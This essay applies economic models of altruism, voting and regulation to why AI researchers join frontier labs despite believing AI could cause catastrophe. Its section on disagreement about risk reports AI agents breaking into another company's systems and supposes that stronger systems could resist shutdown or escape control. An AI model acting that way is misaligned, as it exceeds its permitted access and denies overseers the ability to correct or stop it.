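# How AI researchers weigh personal career payoffs against risks to society

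## The choice a researcher faces

People who build advanced AI systems gain pay and standing from the work, and many find the problems fascinating. Some also believe that the work makes a catastrophe more likely. Nearly all the harm in a catastrophe would fall on other people, which makes it what economists call an externality. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and who neither pay nor receive anything for it. For example, the owner of a factory that pollutes a river keeps the profit while people downstream lose the fish, so the owner pollutes more than they would if the fish were theirs. For AI researchers, the conflict between personal gain and risk to others is sharpest at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

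A remark made at a party has come to stand for this choice. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Michael Nielsen (2023), who has worked both on AI and at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, recalls meeting a senior person from a well-known AI start-up who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 50%. Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked at an AI start-up. They answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes the remark beside a comment by the journalist Andrew Marantz, and lists his New Yorker article "O.K., Doomer" of 18 March 2024 among its sources. Nielsen's account is firsthand and predates that article by more than six months. This is a single anonymous remark, possibly half a joke, but Nielsen describes it as an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several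 times.

By September 2026 people were saying such things under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both believed in the danger but only Coxon had left, so the belief evidently does not determine what a person does about it.

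### What people mean by catastrophe

A "10% chance of catastrophe" can mean very different things. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in an MIT study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Biological extinction is a much higher threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the deaths of billions would not meet it if some people survived. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, uses a threshold between these two. Its much-quoted survey question asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". From here on, catastrophe means that outcome.

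Researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. In the next round, which researchers answered in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That survey probably includes too few people from frontier labs, whose choice is at issue here, because the labs now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

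### Why researchers disagree about the risk

People who expect a catastrophe mostly start from the difficulty of controlling AI. Companies now give AI agents tasks to carry out alone, and an agent pursuing a goal may take steps that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, about 700 agents inside OpenAI broke into another company's systems while trying to solve a problem. A far more capable system that behaved the same way might resist shutdown or treat people as an obstacle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.9%, the highest estimate listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out his argument that control of a superintelligence would have to be permanent. The most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. Nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely,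 this one would be rewriting itself, and nobody gets a second try after extinction. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries less about AI that disobeys. He argues that very capable AI that does as it is told could still help someone design a lethal virus, and that safeguards built into one system do little once other people can build or modify their own.

On the other side, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, puts the risk below 0.01%. According to Koçak and colleagues, he reasons that AI develops gradually, that engineers find countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies, and that new techniques spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Other optimists add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. People who disagree about the risk often also disagree about what AI is. Field (2025),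 in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief: AI as a tool that people can switch off, and AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. (Only a tenth of the people he contacted replied, so the proportions mean little.) Values seem to play a smaller part. Koçak and colleagues compared the stated reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and traced the dispute over existential risk mainly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. A researcher who joins a frontier lab without worrying may think the danger is tiny, so the lack of worry doesn't show whether that researcher is selfish.

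### Grace's developer

Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that researchers who sincerely believe in the danger may still go ahead. She reasoned that the personal downside of running an extinction risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future.

She reasons using expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's value times its probability. For instance, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10.

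Grace imagines a developer who can deploy the largest model yet built or try to call the project off. The developer believes that a large enough model will threaten humanity's existence, but is very unsure how large, and gives this model a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. Calling off the project would severely damage the developer's career. The developer values the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career.

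The developer's possible losses can all be measured in careers. Deploying carries a 1% chance of losing humanity's future, which the developer values at less than ten careers, so the expected loss is less than a tenth of a career. Calling off the project would be "a huge blow" to the developer's career, which is surely a loss of more than a tenth, so the developer deploys. If cancelling would end the career altogether, the developer would have to value humanity's future at more than a hundred careers for cancelling to be the better choice at the same 1% risk.

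The developer makes this choice without malice or miscalculation. They would bear all the losses from being cautious, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. Grace concludes that people in this position will take more risk than is best for society. She makes the same point about a customer who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer believes that giving work to such AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, so they hire the AI and save $9,900.

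Researchers also face a coordination problem. If others will deploy the dangerous system anyway, holding back achieves less, so even people who would have refused as the sole decision-maker have a reason to go along. This is the replacement argument, and people dispute how much it reduces the risk attributable to one person. It does explain how someone can want the whole field to slow down while still working at full speed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

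The figure of ten careers in the developer example is an assumption. Grace's evidence that people have preferences of roughly this kind is that they rarely send large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because declining to help strangers differs from putting them in danger, and many people who give nothing to charity would refuse to endanger their neighbours for money. Grace also expected that in many cases the harm would come decades after the decision, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the proceeds. Someone with Hubinger's timescale would have less time to do so.

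Taking such decisions one at a time creates a further problem. Suppose the developer faces the same choice with ten successive models, each with an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. Every deployment passes the test by itself, yet the chance that at least one model is dangerous is nearly 10% after ten models and about 50% after seventy.

### A worked example

Grace's developer can stop a whole project. Most researchers cannot, and an example for an ordinary employee needs a much smaller probability. Take a researcher with an offer from a frontier lab, and these figures:

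- The private surplus, b, is $3 million. This is what the researcher gains from the risky job over the next best job, in money or its equivalent.
- The marginal risk, δ, is one in 100 million. This is the change in the probability of catastrophe when this one person takes the job.
- The number of people exposed, N, is 8 billion.
- The loss per person, v, is $10 million. This is a money value for what each of them would lose, which here is their life.

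These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. The true δ could be orders of magnitude larger or smaller, or even negative if the researcher's work makes AI safer.

The researcher's own expected loss is δ × v, which is $10 million divided by 100 million, or ten cents. Everyone's combined expected loss is δ × N × v, or $800 million, and expected deaths are δ × N, or 80. The researcher's gain from the job is therefore 30 million times their own expected loss, while the combined expected loss is about 267 times that gain.

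A purely selfish researcher takes the job, while one who values everyone's welfare equally refuses it. For researchers in between, the decision depends on their altruism weight, which is how much they value a unit of another person's welfare relative to a unit of their own.

Fear for their own life gives a selfish researcher almost no reason to refuse. They would refuse only if δ × v exceeded $3 million, so their arrival alone would have to raise the chance of catastrophe by 30 percentage points, and no one person's arrival does that. Self-preservation alone would not stop even Grace's developer, who has a whole model to deploy, if $3 million depended on the deployment. At these values, a 1% risk costs the developer $100,000 in expected personal loss. It costs everyone together $800 trillion, with 80 million expected deaths.

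This sum uses δ, the amount by which one person's decision changes the total chance of catastrophe, rather than the total itself, which the start-up employee puts at 50%. Someone can consistently believe that catastrophe has a 50% chance and that their own job changes that chance by one part in 100 million. If the employee really can't change the total, a short future may even be a reason to enjoy the house and car now.

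The example leaves out people born later and doesn't weigh the benefits of AI against the harm. Benefits can be externalities too, and a researcher who expects AI to cure diseases will want to include them.

### Doing, reasoning and being allowed

People who argue about the house and the car tend to confuse three questions: what researchers do and why, what is rational for them to do given their aims, and what is morally permissible.

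The employee's remark is only a very small piece of evidence about what researchers do. Marantz suggested greed, a subtle form of denial, or ambition as explanations, since people rarely get into the history books for choosing not to build something. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence. It accepts that an engineer may reason much as Grace describes, but treats this as a minor part of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on optimism and on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, and they suspect that many people who quote high probabilities do not feel them as real. Nielsen thinks it is too glib to explain views on the risk by self-interest. He says that some people who worry about the risk have given up fortunes, and that sceptics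 have far more interest in staying alive than in getting rich. The first point is a good one, but the second is weaker because one person's job has little effect on whether that person lives, an effect worth ten cents in the worked example.

In Grace's argument, acting rationally means acting in a way that serves one's goals. Her developer acts rationally given certain values, but a developer who valued humanity's future as much as a thousand careers would be just as rational to cancel. The argument doesn't establish how many real developers hold her developer's values or ever make the calculation, and it doesn't justify those values.

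Nielsen asked whether morality permits the choice when he compared AI researchers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project and wondered what moral choices are open to someone whose work may prove very destructive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AI with bridges. Structural engineers aim to keep the chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%, at least ten thousand times the engineers' limit. The comparison is damning for the industry as a whole, but it concerns the risk of the entire project, and a single employee controls only δ. A welder on a badly designed bridge also adds very little to the chance that it falls. People who accept every number in the example can still disagree about whether this excuses the welder or whether nobody should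 be working on such a bridge at all.

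## The weight given to other people's welfare

Economists have a standard model of how much a person cares about others, much of which they developed to explain why people vote. A voter gives up an hour for a tiny chance of changing who governs millions of people. The model also applies to a researcher who turns down a frontier lab's salary for a tiny chance of sparing billions of people from harm, although it produces some odd results when the sacrifice is as large as a career.

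A person in this model tries to make the following quantity, O, as large as possible:

O = U(own) + θ × the sum of U(others)

U(own) is the person's own welfare and U(others) is the welfare of each other person affected. The altruism weight, θ, is 0 for a purely selfish person and 1 for someone who counts everyone equally. Someone with a weight of 0.1 would give up $1 only if a stranger gained more than $10 from it.

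By 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth thought that most people fall somewhere between pure egoism and pure utilitarianism, counting a neighbour's happiness as some fraction of their own. He also expected the fraction to shrink with social distance, so that a friend would count for more than a stranger. The formula above instead uses the same θ for everyone.

### Why anyone votes

For a purely selfish person, voting in a large election is a waste of time. In *The Ethical Voter*, Goodin and Roberts (1975) quote a character in a B. F. Skinner novel who says a man is more likely to die on his way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot. Millions of people still vote. The usual explanation was that they get some satisfaction from doing their civic duty.

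Goodin and Roberts asked how these dutiful people vote. Other theorists presumed that they vote selfishly. According to Wikisum's *Goodin and Roberts*, a set of anonymous student notes on the paper, the two thought this was a mistake. They reasoned that people have ethical preferences as well as selfish ones, and that because a single vote can do almost nothing for the voter's own interests, the voter is free to do what seems right. The student who wrote the notes objected that if one vote can't advance the voter's own interests, it can't advance their ethical aims either, which seems to undermine the argument.

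Dennis Mueller's *Public Choice III* (2003), a textbook on the economic analysis of politics, covers the ethical voter as one of several proposed solutions to the puzzle of why people vote. According to Wikisum's *Mueller*, he complained that the theory needed to be developed further before anyone could test it.

Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, have an answer to the student's objection and something to test as well. They start from the usual account of what a person gains by voting:

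gain = p × B − c

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, and c is the cost of voting in time and trouble, less any enjoyment. In the selfish version B includes only the voter's own benefit. Edlin and his co-authors add everyone else's:

B = B(self) + α × N × B(soc)

N is the population, B(soc) is the average benefit per person, and α is the altruism weight θ under another letter.

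One vote decides the election only when the others are tied or nearly so, and p is the chance of that. Suppose each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote. With n voters, the margin could then fall anywhere in a range of 0.12n votes, and only about one of those margins is a tie, so p is about 1 in 0.12n. If the country doubles in size, p halves but the number of people who benefit doubles, so the two changes cancel.

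In an election with a million voters, someone to whom the result is personally worth $10,000 gains about eight cents in expectation by voting, which is too little to justify the trip. But if a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, one vote is worth $250 in expectation to the voter's fellow citizens, however large the country is. Someone who gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.1 values that at $25 and votes if the trip costs less. The student's objection fails because the ethical stakes, unlike the selfish ones, grow with the population.

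Some evidence suggests that voters respond to the chance that their vote will decide the election. Turnout is higher in elections that people expect to be close, which is hard to explain by duty, since a citizen's duty is presumably no greater in a close race. But Edlin and colleagues acknowledge that parties and newspapers also give close races more publicity, which could raise turnout by itself. They also cite the 2001 British Election Study, in which 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups such as pensioners and the disabled, while only 25% thought so of benefits for themselves and their families.

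People look less generous in laboratory experiments. Morton and Tyran ran voting experiments with small and large electorates and found that people did not abstain more as the electorate grew, which counts against the idea that they turn out for selfish gain. But most voted for the candidate who paid them the most, and a smaller group voted ethically. If Edlin and his co-authors' account applied to everyone, concern for others would have outweighed self-interest in the larger electorates. Morton and Tyran suggest that the majority enjoy voting for their own side.

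The cancellation also depends on voters being uncertain about one another. Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, uses an objective of the same form, with the weight written as ψ, and derives p from voters' behavior. If everyone knew what share of each side's supporters were altruists, the chance of a tie would usually fall exponentially as the electorate grew. The number of beneficiaries would grow too slowly to offset this, and turnout would fall almost to zero despite the altruism. When those shares are unknown, p falls only in inverse proportion to the size of the electorate, and the cancellation holds. Nobody knows the shares in a real election, so it probably holds there too.

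### From the ballot to the job offer

The researcher's choice has the same parts as the voter's. The private surplus b that a researcher gives up by refusing corresponds to c, what the voter gives up by voting. The researcher's effect on the chance of catastrophe, δ, corresponds to the voter's chance p of deciding the election, and the loss per person, v, corresponds to the benefit per citizen.

The cancellation does not carry over to AI research, though. The voting example has three citizens for every voter, so a large share of the people affected by the decision also take part in it. AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the people exposed to their work. If the relevant workforce were 10,000 people (a figure chosen for illustration), 800,000 people would be exposed for each of them. Researchers also have nothing like the arithmetic of ties for working out how large δ is.

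To find out when a researcher with a given θ takes the job, start with the researcher's own welfare. The job adds b and subtracts an expected personal loss of δv. The other N − 1 people lose δ(N − 1)v between them in expectation, and the researcher counts a fraction θ of that. Taking the job therefore raises O if

b > δv + θδ(N − 1)v

The researcher is indifferent when the two sides are equal. Solving for θ gives the break-even weight:

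θ* = (b − δv) / (δ(N − 1)v)

In the worked example, the numerator is $3 million minus ten cents and the denominator is $800 million, so θ* is 0.00375. A researcher takes the job if they value a stranger's dollar at less than 0.375 cents of their own money, and refuses it if they value it at more.

Refusing the job costs $3 million and prevents 80 expected deaths, or only $37,500 per life. Anyone who would pay more than that to save a stranger should turn the job down. This price doesn't depend on v, so people who dislike putting a money value on a life can still use it. Many people probably wouldn't pay it, if Grace is right about how little people give to strangers.

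Love for family and friends adds almost nothing to the reason to refuse. A researcher who cares about a partner and three children as much as about themselves adds only 40 cents to the ten cents of personal loss, and a hundred equally dear friends would add $10. Nearly all of the reason comes from strangers, because there are 8 billion of them and the formula adds up their losses instead of averaging them. Edgeworth's social distance therefore matters a great deal, since nearly everyone counted in N is distant from the researcher.

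At the break-even weight, the researcher counts their own interests about 267 times as much as a stranger's. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler calls such a multiple M. Whether morality permits a multiple that large is a separate question from whether anyone weighs interests that way.

The personal loss δv is so small that θ* is practically equal to b divided by δNv. Changing any input tenfold therefore changes θ* tenfold:

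| Input | Value in the example | θ* at a tenth of that value | θ* at ten times that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private surplus, b | $3 million | 0.000375 | 0.0375 |
| Marginal risk, δ | 1 in 100 million | 0.0375 | 0.000375 |
| People exposed, N | 8 billion | 0.0375 | 0.000375 |
| Loss per person, v | $10 million | 0.0375 | 0.000375 |

Errors in these estimates can compound. If the surplus were ten times larger and the marginal risk ten times smaller, θ* would be 0.375, and a researcher could care a lot about strangers and still accept. With everything else unchanged, δ would have to fall to about one in 27 billion for a perfectly impartial researcher to be indifferent between accepting and declining.

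A researcher knows the personal payoff, b, fairly well from the contract. Economists disagree about the value of a life, but most of the uncertainty in the weight θ* comes from δ, which is how much the researcher's own work matters. Two researchers who care equally about strangers may therefore make opposite choices because one of them thinks their own work matters more.

### Why researchers can favour a slowdown and keep working

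Edlin and colleagues drew a further conclusion about how people vote, and it has a surprising counterpart among researchers. Once someone is in the booth, choosing one candidate over the other costs nothing. The voter's own benefit and everyone else's both depend on the same tiny p, so p drops out of the comparison, and in a large country even a mostly selfish person should vote for what they think is the common good. (They give the contrast of a private company with four shareholders, where a shareholder might well vote for personal gain.)

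Salaries are different because a researcher who takes the job is certain to be paid, while the harm has probability δ. Since δ is tiny, the harm looks small beside the gain.

Suppose the same researcher is deciding whether to support a slowdown of the whole field in a survey or petition. The slowdown would cost them the full $3 million and cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Their response is very unlikely to bring the slowdown about, but this shrinks the expected loss and the expected benefit by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as in voting. The researcher should support the slowdown if their altruism weight is above roughly four billionths, about a millionth of the weight at which they would refuse the job.

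A majority of AI researchers can favor slowing frontier development in a survey while nearly all of them stay in their jobs, without necessarily being hypocrites or having changed their minds. A very small amount of altruism is enough for a researcher to endorse a slowdown, but resigning takes far more.

### What anyone has measured

Measuring θ requires observing how people trade their own interests against other people's, and votes are one source of evidence. For example, a wealthy voter who supports a surtax on the wealthy to pay for flood defences has put some weight on the common benefit. Kendall and Matsusaka (2026) apply a model of this kind to 168 California ballot propositions from 1986 to 2020, on subjects from tax cuts to capital punishment. Voters may move together for several reasons, such as a shared concern for the common good or simply a moderate proposal that suits many people.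 To distinguish between these reasons, Kendall and Matsusaka have to assume that more of the proposals lie near the political centre than at the extremes, and they acknowledge that assumptions of this sort are untestable.

Hudson and Jones (1994) describe their paper on voters, *The importance of the 'ethical voter'*, as an estimate of altruism. In a later study of British attitudes to tax and public spending, *In search of the good samaritan* (2002), they examined people's preferences on health, education and welfare payments. They found that both self-interest and the public interest shaped these preferences, with the public interest counting slightly more.

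The British result rules out pure selfishness about public spending, but it doesn't show whether anyone's θ is above or below the break-even weight of 0.00375. θ multiplies the loss of each other person separately. If people treat the public interest as a single thing that matters about as much as they do, their θ is close to zero rather than about 1, because that weight is divided among the millions of people who make up the public.

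Experiments on giving come closer to measuring the weight people put on one other person's welfare. In the simplest, the dictator game, someone receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. Experimenters can estimate the weight by varying how much the stranger receives for each dollar given up. Someone who gives when the stranger gets $5 for each dollar, but not when the stranger gets $3, values a dollar for the stranger at between a fifth and a third of a dollar for themselves.

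Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, measured how much weight each person in a large and varied sample of Americans gave to other people's welfare. They separated this from whether the person preferred equal shares or a larger total. People differed considerably in both, and much of the difference was unrelated to the usual social and economic characteristics. An average weight would therefore be a poor guide to any one researcher's, and knowing the researcher's age and income wouldn't help much.

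The weight people give to others' welfare in laboratory games has some connection with how they behave elsewhere. Edlin and his co-authors cite experiments by James Fowler in which college students who voted were more likely to behave altruistically than those who did not. But how someone plays a game over a few dollars may be a poor guide to what they would do with a career at stake.

One obstacle is that games with ordinary exchange rates can distinguish a weight of 0.2 from 0.5, but not 0.001 from 0.01. The threshold in the worked example, 0.00375, lies between those last two. To test whether someone's weight is above or below it, an experimenter would have to offer a stranger $267 for each dollar the person gave up.

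People also don't behave as the simple formula requires, even in small games. Someone with a weight below 1 values their own dollar more than a stranger's, so they should keep everything when each dollar they give up becomes one dollar for the stranger. Yet many people give away part of the money. Under the formula, giving any dollar implies a weight of at least 1, and a person with that weight would also give much of their savings to poorer people, which hardly anyone does. Economists can repair the formula by assuming that each further dollar matters less to the person who holds it, but the weight they estimate then depends on how they model the value of money, which is hard to determine for amounts ranging from $10 to $3 million.

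Evren points out a related problem with large stakes: a real altruist of this type would make "huge sacrifices" to influence a large election if given the chance. Suppose a voter has a weight of 0.1 in a country of 300 million people, and the better candidate is worth $10 to each of them. If the voter knew that their vote would decide the result, they should be willing to pay $300 million to cast it. Evren doesn't worry much about this, because real voters never get such a chance and voting takes little effort. The problem is harder to dismiss for researchers. With a weight of 0.1, a researcher in the worked example should turn down any job with a surplus below $80 million, but many people who are generous in a dictator game would surely take the job.

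The stranger in the game is certain to receive the money, whereas the researcher changes a probability by one part in 100 million. The game is also about giving, while the job exposes people to harm. Grace's evidence from charity has the same weakness. The difference between giving and harming could make the laboratory weight too low for the researcher, while the size of the sacrifice would tend to make it too high.

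Turnout doesn't reveal much about θ either. Suppose someone votes even though it costs them $10. If they think the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, their weight must be at least 0.04, more than ten times the break-even weight in the job example. If they think the candidate is worth $1,000 to each citizen, a weight of 0.0004 is enough, and someone with that weight would take the job. An observer who doesn't know what voters believe can't tell a caring person from one who thinks the election is very important. The same is true of researchers' job choices.

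### Warm glow

Some people may care more about doing the right thing than about what it achieves. The economist James Andreoni called the pleasure of giving "warm glow", and a researcher might refuse a job for a similar feeling, even if refusing does little to reduce the risk to society.

Evren sets out one version of the warm-glow account for voters. A voter works out which act is best for society and gets a fixed satisfaction, D, from doing it. They do it if D is at least as large as what they give up. When D exceeds the most that anyone could give up by voting, a warm-glow voter behaves exactly like an altruist, so Evren can leave open which of the two a voter is. That works when voting takes an hour in a queue. But giving up a job worth an extra $3 million will outweigh most people's D, so someone motivated by warm glow will no longer always act like an altruist.

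A researcher who would get satisfaction worth $500,000 from refusing a risky job turns it down if the surplus from taking it is $300,000 and accepts it if the surplus is $3 million. Raising the marginal risk tenfold, from 80 expected deaths to 800, changes neither decision, because refusing was already the right act and the satisfaction from it, D, stays the same. The higher risk does change the decision of an altruist who gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.001. At 80 expected deaths, the harm to others counts as $800,000 to them and they take the job with the $3 million surplus, but at 800 it counts as $8 million and they refuse.

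If the warm-glow account is right, researchers would respond to pay but hardly at all to evidence about how much their own work matters. Showing them that δ is larger than they thought would change few decisions unless it also changed which act they thought was right. Making it more satisfying to refuse, for instance by admiring people who resign, would change more decisions.

Edlin and colleagues suggest the equivalent test for voters. The weight of a voter's concern for society depends on the chance of deciding the election, but the weight of a sense of duty doesn't, so only the first should grow when a race tightens. They also warn that a theorist who lets the sense of duty vary with the stakes can explain any behaviour, which makes the theory a tautology. The same warning applies to theories about researchers. In the models in Osborne's *Ethical voting and expressive voting* (2025), people's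 motive to vote doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so turnout needn't fall as the electorate grows. Steady turnout in large elections therefore can't settle which account of voting is right.

### What if everyone did the same?

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a model of a person, the partial Kantian, who asks what would happen if others acted the same way. In *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, Dierks, Alger and Laslier (2024) use this model to explain voter turnout. Before acting, the partial Kantian imagines that a share κ of their population does the same thing, and asks how well off they themselves would then be. At κ = 0 this is ordinary selfishness, and at κ = 1 the person imagines everybody doing as they do. The idea resembles Kant's categorical imperative, though Dierks, Alger and Laslier note a philosophical objection that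 a Kantian maxim is not the same as a course of action.

Despite the moral flavour, the partial Kantian doesn't care about anyone else's welfare. That makes a large difference to a researcher deciding on a job. Let R be the part of the risk of catastrophe that would disappear if every researcher with the same choice stayed away, and assume that the risk rises in proportion to how many join. The partial Kantian imagines a share κ of them joining, which puts their own life at risk with probability κR. Ignoring the ten cents from their own arrival, they take the job if

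b > κRv

If R is 10%, even a full Kantian (κ = 1) counts an expected loss of only $1 million and takes the $3 million job. If R is 50%, the imagined loss is $5 million times κ, so the researcher refuses the job if κ is above 0.6. The calculation doesn't include the number of people exposed, so eight billion deaths, including the researcher's, count the same as the researcher's death alone.

Like the partial Kantian, the rule utilitarian described by the economist John Harsanyi imagines everyone following one policy, but picks the policy with the largest total welfare. A rule utilitarian would readily refuse a 10% risk to everyone. The partial Kantian would refuse only if the risk were much higher, because they count only one person's loss.

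The three kinds of researcher respond to different considerations. Altruists in the public choice model care about δ, so the replacement argument can persuade them to accept. It does not sway partial Kantians, because they already imagine others doing as they do. They respond to R, the risk from everyone together, and would be more likely to leave if the whole field looked more dangerous, even if their own role was trivial. People moved by warm glow respond mainly to the pay.

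A partial Kantian also has to decide whom to imagine copying them. Dierks and colleagues let voters imagine either the whole electorate or only the people on their own side, and the choice affects who turns out. If a researcher imagines only colleagues at one lab staying away, R will be small because most of the risk will continue at the other labs, but R will be far larger if they imagine every AI researcher in the world staying away.

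The way risk builds up matters too. Dierks and his co-authors find that when losing parties still get a share of power, almost any amount of Kantian reasoning produces some turnout. When the winner takes everything, the incentive to vote mostly disappears, because a modest change in turnout rarely changes the winner. Similarly, if catastrophe depends on whether the field passes some threshold, a researcher who imagines a small share of colleagues leaving may conclude that the field would cross it anyway, and take the job.

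### Regulating people who count only part of the harm

Some economists take a low weight as given and ask what a government should do about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a researcher or lab developing a technology that could be beneficial or harmful. In one of their examples, the developer and the regulator value a beneficial technology equally, but the developer counts only a fraction β of the loss from a harmful one. In the worked example, β would be almost exactly θ, because the researcher's own share of the total loss is one part in 8 billion. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that β is below 1 and do not estimate it.

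A developer who doesn't feel the full harm of a disaster wants to push development further than the regulator does, even when both hold the same beliefs about the danger. The developer also learns things that the regulator can't see. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that taxing each further step of research, to make the developer feel more of the harm, can go badly wrong. While no disaster happens, the developer grows slightly more optimistic and keeps going, although a regulator with the same information would have stopped.

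They recommend a fixed fee for taking part, no extra tax on research up to a set limit, and a hard stop at that limit. The developer can still stop earlier if it gets bad news. This arrangement gives the regulator the best worst-case result, and the same kind of arrangement remains best when the regulator is unsure what the developer stands to gain or lose. A government could therefore adopt it without knowing how much weight AI researchers give to other people's welfare.

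## What the researcher stands to gain or lose

Researchers weigh other people's welfare, however much they care about it, against what the job is worth to them. In the worked example, the job was worth $3 million, including pay, equity, standing, interesting work, good colleagues and better jobs later on. Only the pay arrives as money, so each of the other benefits is valued at the largest pay cut the researcher would accept to have it. If a researcher would accept a pay cut of up to $200,000 a year to work with a particular team, working with that team is worth $200,000 a year to them.

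A researcher's personal gain from taking a job at a frontier lab is how much better it is for them than their best option outside frontier development. If the lab offers $5 million over four years, the outside job pays $2 million, and the two are otherwise equally attractive, the gain is $3 million. This is still the relevant figure if a second frontier lab offers $4.9 million, only $100,000 less than the first, because turning down one lab for the other does little for anyone's safety. The gain can change over time, since someone who has spent three years at a lab has friends there, and perhaps shares they would forfeit by leaving.

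It is easy to count a researcher's future pay twice, once as a benefit of reputation and again as a benefit of later career options. A researcher may enjoy being admired, and admiration also leads to better-paid jobs. The future pay should be counted only once, and the enjoyment should be counted separately.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) measured how much money biologists gave up for freedom to do research. He surveyed people finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at leading universities and medical centres. In the MIT lecture notes *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) describes the sample as 164 job offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one offer. For every offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, whether it rewarded them for publishing, and whether they could continue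 their own projects.

When Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist, the science-oriented jobs paid about 20% less. They seemed to pay slightly more when he ignored who had received each offer, but that comparison is misleading because the most able biologists may get both more freedom and more money. The science-oriented jobs still paid less when he left out academic jobs, so low university salaries don't fully explain the difference.

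Williams points out that publications also show future employers how good a researcher is, so some of the biologists may have been investing in later pay. The discount may therefore overstate how much biologists love science.

Researchers also vary widely around the average. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about the trade-off between publishing and pay. Some would refuse almost any amount of money to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who cared about recognition or contributing to society wanted more money to give it up, while those who cared about money would accept less. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach found that some even regarded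 publishing as a burden. A secretive company can therefore avoid paying much extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, although it may miss some of the best researchers, who tend to care more about publishing.

These studies cover other sciences, and their findings could raise or lower the estimate of an AI researcher's surplus. Someone who would take a 20% pay cut to work on the largest models, and can do so only at a frontier lab, gains more from the job than the salary shows. At a salary of $1 million a year, the extra gain is $800,000 over four years. But frontier labs now publish less, which lowers the surplus by the same amount for a researcher who would have taken an equal pay cut for the freedom to publish.

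### Three million dollars to someone who is already rich

The break-even weight of 0.00375 treated every dollar as equally valuable to the researcher. The simplest way to let each further dollar matter less is logarithmic utility, in which welfare rises by the same amount every time wealth doubles, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $100 million to $200 million. If W is the researcher's wealth without the job, the welfare gain from a surplus of b is

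gain = ln((W + b) / W)

The harm to other people stays the same however rich the researcher is, so the break-even weight falls in proportion to this gain. Suppose it is 0.00375 for a researcher with $1 million. For richer researchers it is much lower:

| Wealth without the job | Wealth with the extra $3 million | Welfare gain | Break-even weight, θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | 1.39 | 0.00375 |
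| $10 million | $13 million | 0.26 | 0.00071 |
| $100 million | $103 million | 0.03 | 0.00008 |

A researcher with $100 million should refuse the job even if they care about a stranger's welfare only one ten-thousandth as much as their own. If such a person stays, money is probably not the main reason. They may think their work isn't dangerous, or they may stay for the research problems and the prestige, which may appeal to them just as much as they get richer.

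Larger offers also tempt people less than their size suggests. For the researcher with $1 million, raising the surplus from $3 million to $30 million multiplies the welfare gain by only about 2.5. The break-even weight rises to 0.0093, but would rise to 0.0375 if every dollar counted equally.

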